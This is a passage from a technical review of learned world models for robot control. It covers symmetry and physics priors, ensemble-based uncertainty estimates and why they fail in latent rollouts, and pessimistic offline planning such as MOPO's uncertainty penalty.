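A restriction on the model's form makes the growth of errors more predictable. SALT, the latent model that Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, multiplies the latent state by a matrix that depends only on the action, then adds a term that also depends only on the action. If $\varepsilon_j$ is the new error at step $j$ and $A_i$ is the matrix for step $i$, the total error after $H$ steps is

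$$\delta_H=\sum_{j=1}^{H}A_HA_{H-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\,\varepsilon_j.$$

For a given sequence of actions, an early error therefore grows or shrinks in the same way in familiar and unfamiliar states. The dynamics do not limit the size of new errors, however. The drawback is that the encoder must find a representation in which such simple dynamics are adequate.

On four visual planning tasks, SALT's one-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times that of a conventional model, yet SALT raised average success from 82.7 to 92.7 percent. In a cube-moving task, failures in which a plan looked good beforehand and much worse afterward fell from 23.3 to 2.0 percent of episodes. SALT also used multi-step training, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the restricted form.

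Adding noise to the inputs during training is an easier way to prepare a model for its own mistakes. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to continue planetary orbits. When they trained it on clean past positions, small errors accumulated until the predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. A moderate amount of noise made long predictions much more accurate, but too much obscured the orbit.

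### Symmetry

Symmetry is the first assumption on this scale that can let a model use data about one situation as data about another. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Morphological-Symmetry-Equivariant Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network for Robotic Dynamics Learning*, describe a four-legged robot's mirror symmetry as swapping the left and right front legs and the left and right hind legs. Mirroring the whole state of a robot like ANYmal also reverses the sign of quantities such as its sideways velocity and turning rate.

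Let $M$ be this mirror operation. A model $f$ is equivariant if mirroring its inputs mirrors its prediction:

$$f(Ms,Ma)=M f(s,a).$$

Suppose the real robot has the same symmetry. If action $a$ takes it from $s$ to $s'$, then the mirrored action takes it from $Ms$ to $Ms'$, and the model's error on the mirrored step is

$$\|f(Ms,Ma)-Ms'\|=\|M(f(s,a)-s')\|=\|f(s,a)-s'\|.$$

The last equality holds because swapping numbers and reversing signs doesn't change a vector's length. A model that learned only from left turns is therefore exactly as accurate on the mirrored right turns. But no fall is the mirror image of a normal stride, so mirroring Singh's recording could not have produced the falls it lacks.

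The same argument applies to rotations. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) trained latent models on a limited range of orientations, such as a 90-degree wedge, and tested them on the rest. The equivariant models had the same error at every orientation. Ordinary networks with more parameters had 12.7 times as much error at the worst unseen orientation as at the training orientations in a two-dimensional task, and 17.2 times as much in a three-dimensional one. On recorded movements of real robot arms, the ordinary network's error rose elevenfold, while the equivariant model's stayed constant.

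Error that is constant across orientations can still be large. In the three-dimensional task, the equivariant model's squared error was 0.43, where predicting no change would score 1. The ordinary networks were at least as accurate at familiar orientations. Wang also got much of the benefit without a special architecture by adding rotated copies of the data to an ordinary network's training. That network's error at unseen orientations was only 1.06 to 1.46 times its error at familiar ones. This method requires the same knowledge of the symmetry but doesn't give an exact guarantee.

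An equivariant model can also make control more consistent. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, an ordinary model's angle error rose by 9.6 degrees at unseen orientations, while the equivariant model's fell by 1.0 degree. Exact consistency is guaranteed only if the planner also respects the symmetry.

*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) extends the argument to rollouts of any length and to combinations of symmetries. For example, if a system has six independent mirror symmetries, checking those six covers all 64 combinations. The paper also proves a converse, that a model whose error is constant for every possible world with the symmetry must be equivariant. An ordinary network therefore cannot have this guarantee by construction.

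### Physics equations and conservation laws

A physics equation rules out far more than a symmetry does, because it predicts the motion itself. Since the equation is rarely complete, developers often add a learned correction, called a residual:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t;\phi)+r_\theta(s_t,a_t).$$

$F$ advances the state according to known physics with parameters $\phi$, such as masses and lengths, and the network $r_\theta$ learns the error in $F$'s predictions. For a walking robot, $F$ might contain the equations of rigid bodies, and $r_\theta$ would learn motor delays and how the ground deforms. The model of Ni and colleagues is an extreme case in which the assumed physics is that nothing moves.

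Outside the training data, the physics part still applies, but the learned residual may not. A developer can therefore limit the residual to size $b$, for instance with layer normalization. The one-step error is then at most the error of the physics alone plus $b$. A small $b$ prevents large wrong corrections, but it also leaves the model unable to correct a large error in the physics.

Such a mistake can be as simple as one wrong number. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, simulated lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. If $\theta$ is the lamp's angle, $L$ its effective length and $\ddot u$ the ceiling's acceleration, the lamp obeys

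$$\ddot\theta+2\zeta\omega\dot\theta+\omega^2\sin\theta=-\frac{\ddot u}{L}\cos\theta,\qquad \omega^2=\frac gL,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\zeta$ sets the damping. With the correct length, this equation predicted the lamp's position to within 11.5 millimeters. With a wrong length, the error was 175 to 214 millimeters. A learned video model that received the same wrong length was off by only 38 to 39 millimeters, because it inferred the lamp's timing from the image.

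A learned residual could correct the wrong length, but only if it learned the missing terms, one of which is the difference between the assumed and true values of $g/L$, multiplied by $\sin\theta$. For small swings, $\sin\theta$ is almost linear in $\theta$, so a network trained only on small swings could fit the data and still give the wrong correction at 60 degrees. Re-estimating $L$ instead would fix the equation at every angle.

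A conservation law assumes less than a full equation of motion, only that some quantity, such as energy or momentum, stays constant. Wang shows that if a model changes such a quantity by at most $\eta$ per step, the error in that quantity after $T$ steps is at most $T\eta$. An error of 0.1 percent of the initial energy per step would add up to at most 10 percent over 100 steps, even in a chaotic system whose other errors grow exponentially. The system has to obey the law, though. A walking robot's motors add energy and its footfalls remove it, so a model that held the robot's energy constant would be wrong at every stride.

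### Objects, causal graphs and programs

Another assumption is that the world consists of separate objects that affect one another in limited ways. An object-based model gives each object its own state and applies the same learned rule to every object or pair of objects. Ten objects with ten possible states each can form ten billion scenes, but a shared rule for pairs has to cover only 100 combinations. The model can therefore handle a new scene as long as its pairs are familiar.

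A causal graph specifies which quantities can influence which others. If the state has parts $s^1,\dots,s^n$, the model predicts each part only from its direct causes $\mathrm{pa}(i)$:

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p\big(s^i_{t+1}\mid \mathrm{pa}(i)\big).$$

If the graph has no arrow from floor color to a robot's speed, a new floor color cannot change the predicted speed. But if the graph omits an arrow for a real influence, the model cannot learn that influence, however much data it has.

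Interactions also weaken the guarantees for separate objects. If two blocks never touch, a model can rotate each one independently without changing its error. Wang points out that once the blocks push each other, only rotating the whole scene remains an exact symmetry. The model must then learn the effect of each new arrangement from data.

Some models keep objects separate without an explicit object structure. Li and colleagues fine-tuned six large video models on scenes with a single lamp, then tested them on scenes with two or three unfamiliar objects. All six kept the objects apart. For three of the models, the swing lengths inferred from the predicted motion correlated with the true lengths at 0.92 to 0.96. Two smaller networks trained only on the lamp videos merged three objects into one. Broad pretraining apparently gave the large models some of the structure that an object-based design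 would have built in.

The strictest option is to write the dynamics as a program or formula. A program might contain the rule that a door opens only if the agent carries the key, and that rule would apply in rooms of any size. For physical systems, symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. The formula is readable and, if correct, can extrapolate exactly. But the search has to start from the right variables, and a short program is poor at describing complicated interactions such as the contact between a foot and gravel.

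### Whether large models learn the laws anyway

If a large network learned the laws of motion from data, developers would have less reason to build them in. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used planetary orbits to test whether a transformer would learn them. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, and it predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

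They then used an inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalizes from very little data. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose answers depended only on the state of the orbit, meaning the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should give similar answers for similar states. The transformer often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

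In another test, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of gravity, then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the masses divided by the squared distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't include distance. The same search found the correct law for a model that had access to the true state. So the transformer didn't need one consistent law of gravity to predict orbits accurately.

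Liu and colleagues traced part of this failure to the design. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbors. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network could see. With only the last two positions, the network had something close to Newton's forces, and its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999). With 100 positions, that $R^2$ fell to about 0.9, but the shape of the orbit's ellipse became almost perfectly readable, which is closer to Kepler's account of orbits.

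The network with the long history also predicted future positions more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. A developer choosing by ordinary test error would have picked it over the force-based network. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to generalize better to truly new situations, but their experiments don't test that.

Results for video models are mixed. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) covers eight models and 40 tasks, and compares measurements from generated videos, such as positions and angles, with physical laws. It finds that smooth, coherent videos often fail these tests. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites evidence that larger video models still imitate the nearest training example when a scene lies outside their training range. But it also finds that researchers can tell from a model's internal activity whether a motion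 is physically plausible, even when the model generates an implausible one.

The hanging-lamp experiments offer the strongest evidence that video models can learn a law. A real pendulum takes longer to complete a wider swing, and its period is 7.1 percent longer when released from 60 degrees than from 10. This effect made up only 0.74 percent of the squared movement in the training videos, but five of the six fine-tuned models still reproduced it after seeing two seconds of motion. Four of the models also timed the swings correctly in nearly every test with lamps shorter or longer than any in the training data.

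Given a single image, only one model reproduced the effect, in three of four runs. In two others, a lamp released at 60 degrees stayed motionless in the air. Li and colleagues attribute this to a failure to infer the starting state, since the lamp swung properly when the same models were shown it moving.

Brief collisions were harder. When a rocking block hit the floor, the predicted drop in its speed was only 31 percent of the true drop. This matters for legged robots because each step is a collision.

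### How a wrong assumption shows up

On flat ground, a robot moves the same way whichever compass direction it faces. Suppose that on a hillside, the same command moves it at 0.4 meters per second uphill and 0.6 downhill. A rotation-symmetric model without information about the slope must predict the same speed for both directions. With equal data from each, its best prediction is 0.5. The residuals (real speed minus predicted speed) are then consistently −0.1 uphill and +0.1 downhill. More data makes this pattern clearer but doesn't remove it. Adding the slope's direction to the state removes it, because the model can then rotate the robot and the hill together.

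A damaged leg breaks the mirror symmetry in the same way. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) measures the break by the largest difference between the real system's response to a mirrored input and the mirror image of its response to the original input. A perfectly symmetric model's worst error is at least half this difference. For example, if the same command moves the healthy left knee by 1.0 degree and the damaged right knee by 0.6, a symmetric model predicts the same movement for both, so it is off by at least 0.2 degrees on one of them.

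How the error divides between the legs depends on the data. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) gives a lower bound that weights each squared error by how often the situation occurs. If 90 percent of the recorded commands go to the healthy knee, the best symmetric prediction is 0.96 degrees. It misses the healthy knee by 0.04 degrees and the damaged one by 0.36, but the average miss is only 0.07. A developer needs to check the residuals for the damaged right knee, which make up just 10 percent of the recording.

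A local break in symmetry can also distort decisions elsewhere. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) considers a robot whose move works in one orientation but hits an obstacle in another. A policy trained as if the move worked in both misjudges the move and every route that depends on it. As with reward errors in the simulation lemma, a one-step value error of at most $\delta$ can grow to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in the final values.

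When a symmetry holds in some places but not others, one remedy is to train two predictors on the same data, one constrained to be symmetric and one unconstrained. The two can agree where the symmetry holds, but only the unconstrained predictor can fit the data where it fails. Unusually large disagreement therefore shows where the robot should stop relying on symmetry, and the robot keeps the benefit of symmetry everywhere else.

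Building a symmetry into a world model may be worthwhile even when the symmetry is imperfect. When Wang broke the symmetry of a simulated world, the equivariant model's error at unseen orientations rose, but it stayed below the ordinary network's even when the break exceeded 50 percent.

With a physics model, the developer can sometimes correct the assumption itself. *Fast and Modular Whole-Body Lagrangian Dynamics of Legged Robots with Changing Morphology* (2025) derives equations for a robot's body and a single leg, then copies the leg's equations to build a model of the whole robot. The model can then adapt to an injury without new derivations, and the paper includes experiments on damaged physical robots. Either repair requires detecting the damage first. Data recorded while all four legs worked contains no sign of it, and the two predictors will start to disagree only after the robot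 has taken some steps on the damaged leg and learned from them.

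## Measuring a world model's uncertainty

Built-in structure rules out only some errors, so a developer also needs to know where the model is likely to be wrong. The usual method is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. For models that predict in physical coordinates, this ensemble disagreement ranks predictions well by reliability, but it can badly understate the size of the errors. In latent world models, disagreement can fall during a rollout while the error grows.

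### The probabilistic ensemble

A probabilistic ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. Given a state and an action, network $b$ outputs a mean $\mu_b$ and a variance $\sigma_b^2$ for each number in the next state. The variance comes from the training loss,

$$\frac{(y-\mu_b)^2}{2\sigma_b^2}+\frac12\log\sigma_b^2,$$

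where $y$ is the recorded outcome. A small variance makes errors expensive, and a large one costs something through the logarithm. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error, so a network that has seen many footsteps on loose gravel learns a large variance there.

With $B$ networks and an average prediction $\bar\mu$, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_{b}\sigma_b^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_{b}(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

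*WIMLE* (2026), a method that gives doubtful imagined data less weight in training, uses this split. The second part estimates epistemic uncertainty because the networks all fit the same outcomes where data are plentiful, but their predictions depend more on their random starting weights where data are sparse.

Suppose five networks predict that a robot's tilt after the next step will be 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 degrees, with variances of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The average variance is 1. The average prediction is 5, so the variance of the means is $(16+4+0+4+16)/5=8$. The total variance is 9, which is a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and 8 of that 9 is epistemic. If all five networks predicted 5 degrees with a variance of 9, the total would be the same, but all of it would be aleatoric.

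The aleatoric part is easy to get wrong. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) traces the low aleatoric uncertainty of Li and colleagues' ANYmal model to the training code, which draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and penalizes the sample's squared error. On average that penalty is $(\mu_b-y)^2+\sigma_b^2$, which is lowest at zero variance however noisy the world is. Li and colleagues had taken the low uncertainty as a sign that the robot's environment has little randomness. On artificial data with known noise, the sampled loss gave a standard deviation 22 times too small, while the loss above came within 2 percent of the true value on average. The mistake did not affect the policy's rewards, because the system penalizes only the epistemic part.

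### Cheaper ensembles and other estimates

Five separate networks take five times as much compute to train and run as one. The ANYmal model saves most of that compute by attaching five small output heads to one shared network. By Singh's count, each ensemble member shares 89 percent of its parameters with the others. The heads' predictions cannot differ over anything that the shared features leave out. When Singh trained independent networks, the ratio of error to disagreement after 100 steps improved by a factor of 1.8. However, the independent networks had more parameters in total, and a test with matched sizes was too small to confirm the gain.

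A Gaussian process compares a new input with every recorded one and bases its prediction mainly on the most similar ones. With the usual measures of similarity, the variance of its prediction rises as the input moves away from the data, as a developer would want. But the standard calculation needs a table with an entry for every pair of data points, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of points. For the 180,000 transitions in Li and colleagues' hour of walking, the table would have about 32 billion entries.

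Other methods approximate Bayesian inference, in which every possible set of network weights contributes to the prediction according to how well it explains the data. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off a random subset of its units each time, and measures the spread of the outputs. The Laplace approximation samples weights from a bell curve centered on the trained ones. Both methods need only one trained network, but they sample only variations of it.

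Dropout's uncertainty estimate also depends on the dropout rate, which is a further weakness. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) compared dropout with a five-headed ensemble as a signal for cutting training rollouts short, using simulated ANYmal data. Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.8 raised the estimated uncertainty early in a rollout from 0.08 to 0.38, and the cutoff clearly worked only at the highest rate. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz preferred the ensemble because it has no dropout rate to set.

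Results for image classifiers suggest that the ranking of these methods depends on the problem. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), a full ensemble detected unfamiliar images better than two kinds of ensemble that need fewer computing resources on the large ImageNet benchmark, but slightly worse than both on the smaller CIFAR-100. Dropout did worse than a single ordinary network on both benchmarks.

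A developer can also ignore the predictions and measure how far an input lies from the training data. The distance is easy to interpret for physical quantities such as joint angles. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) points out that nearby states in a latent model may correspond to physically impossible outcomes. A distance computed from the state alone also fails to detect an unfamiliar action in a familiar state.

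| Method | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | One training run and one prediction per member | Members share errors that come from the data or the design |
| Several heads on a shared network | Little more than one network | Heads cannot disagree about what the shared features omit |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One training run, often 10 to 20 predictions | The result depends on the dropout rate |
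| Laplace approximation | One training run, a fitting step and many predictions | Covers only variations on one trained network |
| Gaussian process | Grows with the cube of the number of data points | Impractical for large datasets, and depends on the chosen measure of similarity |
| Distance to the data | A search through stored examples, or a fitted summary of them | Closeness may not mean physical similarity |

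### Why members can agree and be wrong

The error of member $b$ is $c+d_b$, where $c$ is the error of the average prediction and the $d_b$ average to zero. Disagreement measures only the size of the $d_b$. If the robot in the earlier example ends up tilted by 15 degrees, the average prediction is off by 10 degrees, while the error estimated from the spread of the means is about 2.8 degrees.

The shared error comes from the training data or design that the members have in common. If all five were trained on recordings without a fall, all five may predict that a stumbling robot recovers. On a hillside, five rotation-symmetric models without information about the slope would all predict the same speed in every direction. Their disagreement would be zero, and each would model the difference between uphill and downhill as random noise. A developer would wrongly conclude that the error was aleatoric.

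Singh measured the shortfall on the network that Li and colleagues released. If the network's errors followed a normal distribution with the predicted spread, 68 percent of them would lie within one standard deviation, but only 16 percent did after one step. The disagreement would have to be 6.6 times as large to reach 68 percent after one step, and 31 times as large after 100 steps. A developer who subtracts the disagreement from the reward as a penalty can adjust the penalty's weight to correct a constant factor, but not one that grows along the rollout.

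Part of this growth occurs because the code feeds the average of the five predictions back to every ensemble member during a rollout. All five therefore start each step from the same history, and their predictions can differ only over that step. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation after 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent, but the ensemble was still far too confident.

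Disagreement ranked errors much better than it estimated their size. Over the first 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 means both put the predictions in the same order. The released network may have trained on these recordings, but in a separate test on episodes that Singh's own ensembles had never seen, disagreement also ranked errors better than a simple count of the steps since the start. For a model in physical coordinates, disagreement is therefore useful for deciding which predictions to trust less, even though its numerical value means little.

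### Latent rollouts that return to familiar states

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement also tracks error in the recurrent state-space model, the latent model behind Dreamer. While the agent acts in the real environment, an encoder uses each new camera image to correct the model's latent state. During imagined rollouts there are no images, so nothing corrects the state.

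They trained agents on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker forward. They ran each task with five random seeds for both a continuous and a categorical latent state. Alongside each model, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state, and used the networks' disagreement as the uncertainty estimate.

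For each trained model, they ran 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random states. From these rollouts, they picked the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts, then ran ten new imagined rollouts from each. To measure physical error, they had trained the model with an extra decoder that turns latent states into physical ones. The decoder had a negligible effect on the agents' performance. They replayed the imagined actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the decoded ones.

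Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts while the physical error accumulated. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement was high at first, so it detected the unfamiliar situation, but it quickly fell to the level of the familiar starts even though the error kept growing. When real images corrected the latent state at every step, the error stayed low from familiar starts and shrank from unfamiliar ones.

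Across 5,000 rollouts for each setting, uncorrected imagination also systematically predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions, while the image-corrected predictions were accurate. Dreamer trains its policy on uncorrected imagination, so this bias could lead to model exploitation.

Berger and colleagues explain this with an attractor, a region of latent space that pulls rollouts toward it. The latent model learns from sequences of mostly familiar states, so it may map an unfamiliar state to a more typical one. Suppose a toppling robot's tilt starts at 10 degrees and grows by 10 percent per step, reaching about 26 degrees after ten steps. If the latent model instead shrinks any deviation from normal walking by 20 percent per step, it predicts a tilt of about 1 degree. The ensemble then receives an ordinary walking state as input, so its members will probably agree even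 though the predicted tilt is off by about 25 degrees. If ordinary walking also earns high rewards, the model predicts a high reward for a robot that is falling over.

Models that operate on physical coordinates tend to fail in the opposite direction. They usually have no encoder that has learned to represent everything as a typical state, and a predicted joint speed can keep growing far beyond anything in the data. The further it goes, the less the training data constrain the ensemble members, so their disagreement usually rises with the error. Berger and colleagues show an ensemble of this kind, for a simulated runner, making unstable predictions from an unfamiliar starting state.

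The attractor remains a hypothesis. The evidence for it is a set of two-dimensional pictures of how latent states move, drawn from the best training run for each task and its most and least uncertain rollouts. Berger and colleagues call these observations, not definitive findings. They suspect the cause is how such models learn their latent space, but leave a formal account to future work. The physical model in the comparison also ran in a different simulated environment.

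Another weakness is that the unfamiliar starts were picked for their high disagreement. Part of any extreme reading is chance, so disagreement would probably fall somewhat afterward even without an attractor. But chance cannot explain why the error grew while disagreement stayed low, which also happened from familiar starts. The evidence that disagreement fails to track error is therefore stronger than the evidence that an attractor causes the failure.

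### Tests on other latent models and a proposed repair

Joint-embedding models predict a learned summary of the next image without reconstructing the image. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five such models, trained from different seeds, on the simulated cheetah. When the actions came from a trained policy, the models' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with their error. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. The predicted states moved toward the training data, which is necessary for an attractor, but the combined test that Vakalis had fixed in advance did not establish that there was one.

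Adding the distance to the training data helped slightly in these five models. But when Vakalis applied the same formula, without refitting it, to two other families of latent models, adding the distance lowered the correlation from 0.776 to 0.756 in one and from 0.417 to 0.388 in the other.

Some latent models may not return to familiar states. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) finds that actions push predicted states away from those in the data, and that errors then compound much as they do in physical coordinates. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) also reports that predicted states drift far from the encoded true states before the distance levels off. But the paper measures distance to the true state at the same time step, so a prediction that settled on a familiar but wrong state could produce a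 similar pattern.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, cite the result of Berger and colleagues and propose a repair for models with categorical latent states. Their model treats its output for each possible next state as an amount of evidence. If $S$ is the total evidence for a transition and $W$ is a fixed constant, its doubt is

$$u=\frac{W}{W+S}.$$

With $W=2$, the doubt $u$ is 1 percent when the evidence is 198 and 50 percent when it is 2. An extra training loss pulls the evidence toward zero, so evidence stays high only for state-action pairs the agent has experienced. Trust in a rollout is roughly the product of $1-u$ over all its steps.

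Because trust is a product, it cannot recover when a rollout returns to familiar states. For example, two steps with 50 percent doubt each leave trust at 25 percent or less for the rest of the rollout. This addresses the pattern that Berger and colleagues found from unfamiliar starts. It is less clear that the method helps with familiar starts, because if every step looks well supported, trust will fall only slowly while the error accumulates.

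Wen and colleagues tested their method on four world models, two recurrent and two based on transformers. In one test, they opened a sealed room in a maze after training and scored how well views of this room could be distinguished from familiar views, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Doubt scored between 0.77 and 0.96 on the four models. An ensemble of full DreamerV3 models scored 0.21 because it usually assigned lower uncertainty to the new room than to familiar views.

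In another test, Wen and colleagues replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. On a walking task, the disagreement of a small latent ensemble barely changed in DreamerV3 but rose about fourfold in one of the two transformer models. The Monte Carlo dropout estimate also rose more than fourfold in that model but fell by 95 percent in the other. A developer therefore cannot tell from a model's architecture type whether an uncertainty estimate will work. Wen and colleagues' own estimate rose in every case they report, but the test shows only that it responds to random actions, not that it matches the model's error.

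Wen and colleagues also checked the error directly by discarding the fifth of imagined steps with the lowest trust. Over whole rollouts, this was no better than discarding the latest steps, since later predictions are worse on average. When they compared only predictions at the same step of a rollout, discarding those with the lowest trust still reduced the error by up to 23 percent. Using the spread of the predicted distribution to choose which to discard reduced it by almost nothing on two of three tasks.

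### One model with a spread of futures

Several recent models avoid the extra computation of an ensemble by predicting a distribution over futures with a single network. *VJEPA* (2026) does this for joint-embedding models, and *EpicWorldModel* (2026) treats several futures sampled from one model as members of an ensemble. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) argues that a model should keep distinct outcomes separate, such as a foot slipping or holding on gravel, because a single bell curve has only one center and blends them.

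However, the spread of sampled futures shows the range of outcomes that one trained network predicts, which is different from disagreement between models. This range can be narrow simply because the training data lacked the alternatives. For example, if the robot never falls in the training data, the model may sample a thousand futures in which the robot stays upright.

For video models, which often have billions of parameters, even five copies take too much compute. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead train a smaller network that takes a video model's internal activity as input and predicts how likely each small part of the generated video is to be accurate. Higher confidence went with lower error on test videos of a robot arm, but the correlations were weak, at −0.373 for one version and −0.172 for another.

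Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 movements of a real arm under unfamiliar conditions, such as new lighting or a towel attached to the gripper. In the examples they show, the method marked invented objects and other distortions as uncertain. They acknowledge that the method's confidence is theoretically guaranteed to be accurate only within the training distribution. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes this as a general limit of current methods for video models.

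### Checking an estimate before relying on it

Since the same estimate can work in one model and fail in another, a developer has to test it on the model in question. The test needs real outcomes for comparison:

1. Keep whole episodes out of the model's training. Start rollouts from their recorded states, feed in the recorded actions and save the error and the uncertainty at every step. Run the ensemble exactly as policy training will, since feeding back the average prediction changes the disagreement.
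2. Plot the average error and the average uncertainty against the rollout step. The two curves need not have the same height, but both should rise. If uncertainty levels off or falls while the error grows, the estimate is unreliable from that step on.
3. Compute the rank correlation between error and uncertainty across rollouts, separately at each step. A pooled correlation can look impressive merely because both quantities grow with time.
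4. Repeat the plot and the correlation for unfamiliar starts. Choose these by a criterion other than the uncertainty estimate, for example by leaving all of the fastest walking out of the training data.

For $n$ rollouts without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between rollout $i$'s rank by error and its rank by uncertainty. Suppose five rollouts, ordered from the smallest error to the largest, rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 by uncertainty. The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho=1-24/120=0.8$.

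Five rollouts are too few for a firm conclusion, and overlapping stretches of one recording are not independent evidence. Singh's 200 seconds of walking contained only 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. If the size of the uncertainty matters as well as its ranking, the developer should also count how many errors fall within one standard deviation at each step, because uncertainty that is well calibrated after one step may be far off after 100.

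Recorded actions test the model only near the old policy's behavior. In Vakalis's experiment, a correlation of 0.678 under a trained policy vanished under random actions. A developer who can run a simulator or the robot should therefore repeat the check with actions from the new policy. If the developer has only an hour of recorded walking, the closest substitute is to hold out the most unusual movements and see whether the uncertainty rises before the predictions fail.

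## Planning conservatively with a learned world model

An uncertainty estimate improves a policy only if the planner uses it. A robot that can keep collecting data often benefits from optimism about uncertain actions, because trying them shows how good they are. Offline learning cannot correct its estimates this way. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that offline methods therefore do the opposite and deliberately underestimate the value of actions that the data cover poorly. This approach, called pessimism or conservatism, steers the policy away from those actions, even when they would have been better.

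A pessimistic planner can lower the rewards of uncertain steps, stop imagined rollouts early, plan for the worst plausible model, or lower its value estimates for imagined data. The main alternative to pessimism is to average over all plausible models.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The simplest method lowers the reward at each imagined step:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

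Here $u$ is an uncertainty estimate, such as ensemble disagreement, and $\lambda$ sets the price of one unit of it. Suppose a robot can run, trot or creep, and the model predicts the return and the total uncertainty of each plan:

| Plan | Predicted return | Uncertainty | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 100 | 40 | **92** | 60 | 20 |
| Trot | 80 | 12 | 77.6 | **68** | 56 |
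| Creep | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | **60** |

The planner chooses running when $\lambda$ is 0.2, trotting when it is 1 and creeping when it is 2. It chooses trotting for any $\lambda$ between about 0.71 and 1.67. If the uncertainty estimates were all half as large, $\lambda$ would have to double to give the same choices, so a value of $\lambda$ is meaningful only for the estimate it multiplies.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, showed when such a penalty gives a guarantee. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true return and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the model. The difference between them is

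$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\hat P,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(\mathbb E_{\hat P}[V(s_{t+1})]-\mathbb E_{P}[V(s_{t+1})]\big)\Big],$$

where $V$ is the policy's true value function and the outer average runs over the model's own rollouts. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than the total variation between the predicted and true next states. Each inner difference is then at most $u/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\lambda=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ makes the penalized return $\tilde J(\pi)$ a lower bound on the true one. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest penalized return, then for any other policy $\pi$,

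$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tilde J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tilde J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi)-2\lambda U(\pi),$$

where $U(\pi)$ is the discounted total of the uncertainty that $\pi$ meets in the model. The policy that recorded the data should meet little uncertainty, so the new policy should do at least about as well as the old one.

In practice, this $\lambda$ is too cautious. At a discount factor of 0.99 it equals 99, so a total variation of 0.01 results in a penalty of 0.99, nearly all the reward a step can earn. A penalty this large assumes that every wrong prediction makes the robot lose its entire remaining return. Neural networks also have no guaranteed error bound. Yu and colleagues therefore tune $\lambda$ and use the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts as $u$. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

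A penalty allows the policy to go outside the data when the predicted gain is large enough. Yu and colleagues took recordings of HalfCheetah running and changed the reward to favor jumping. MOPO reached a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for the same method without a penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) helps explain this result. Its tests show that uncertainty penalties detect wrong predictions better than they detect distance from the data, and that a model can remain accurate some way outside the data.

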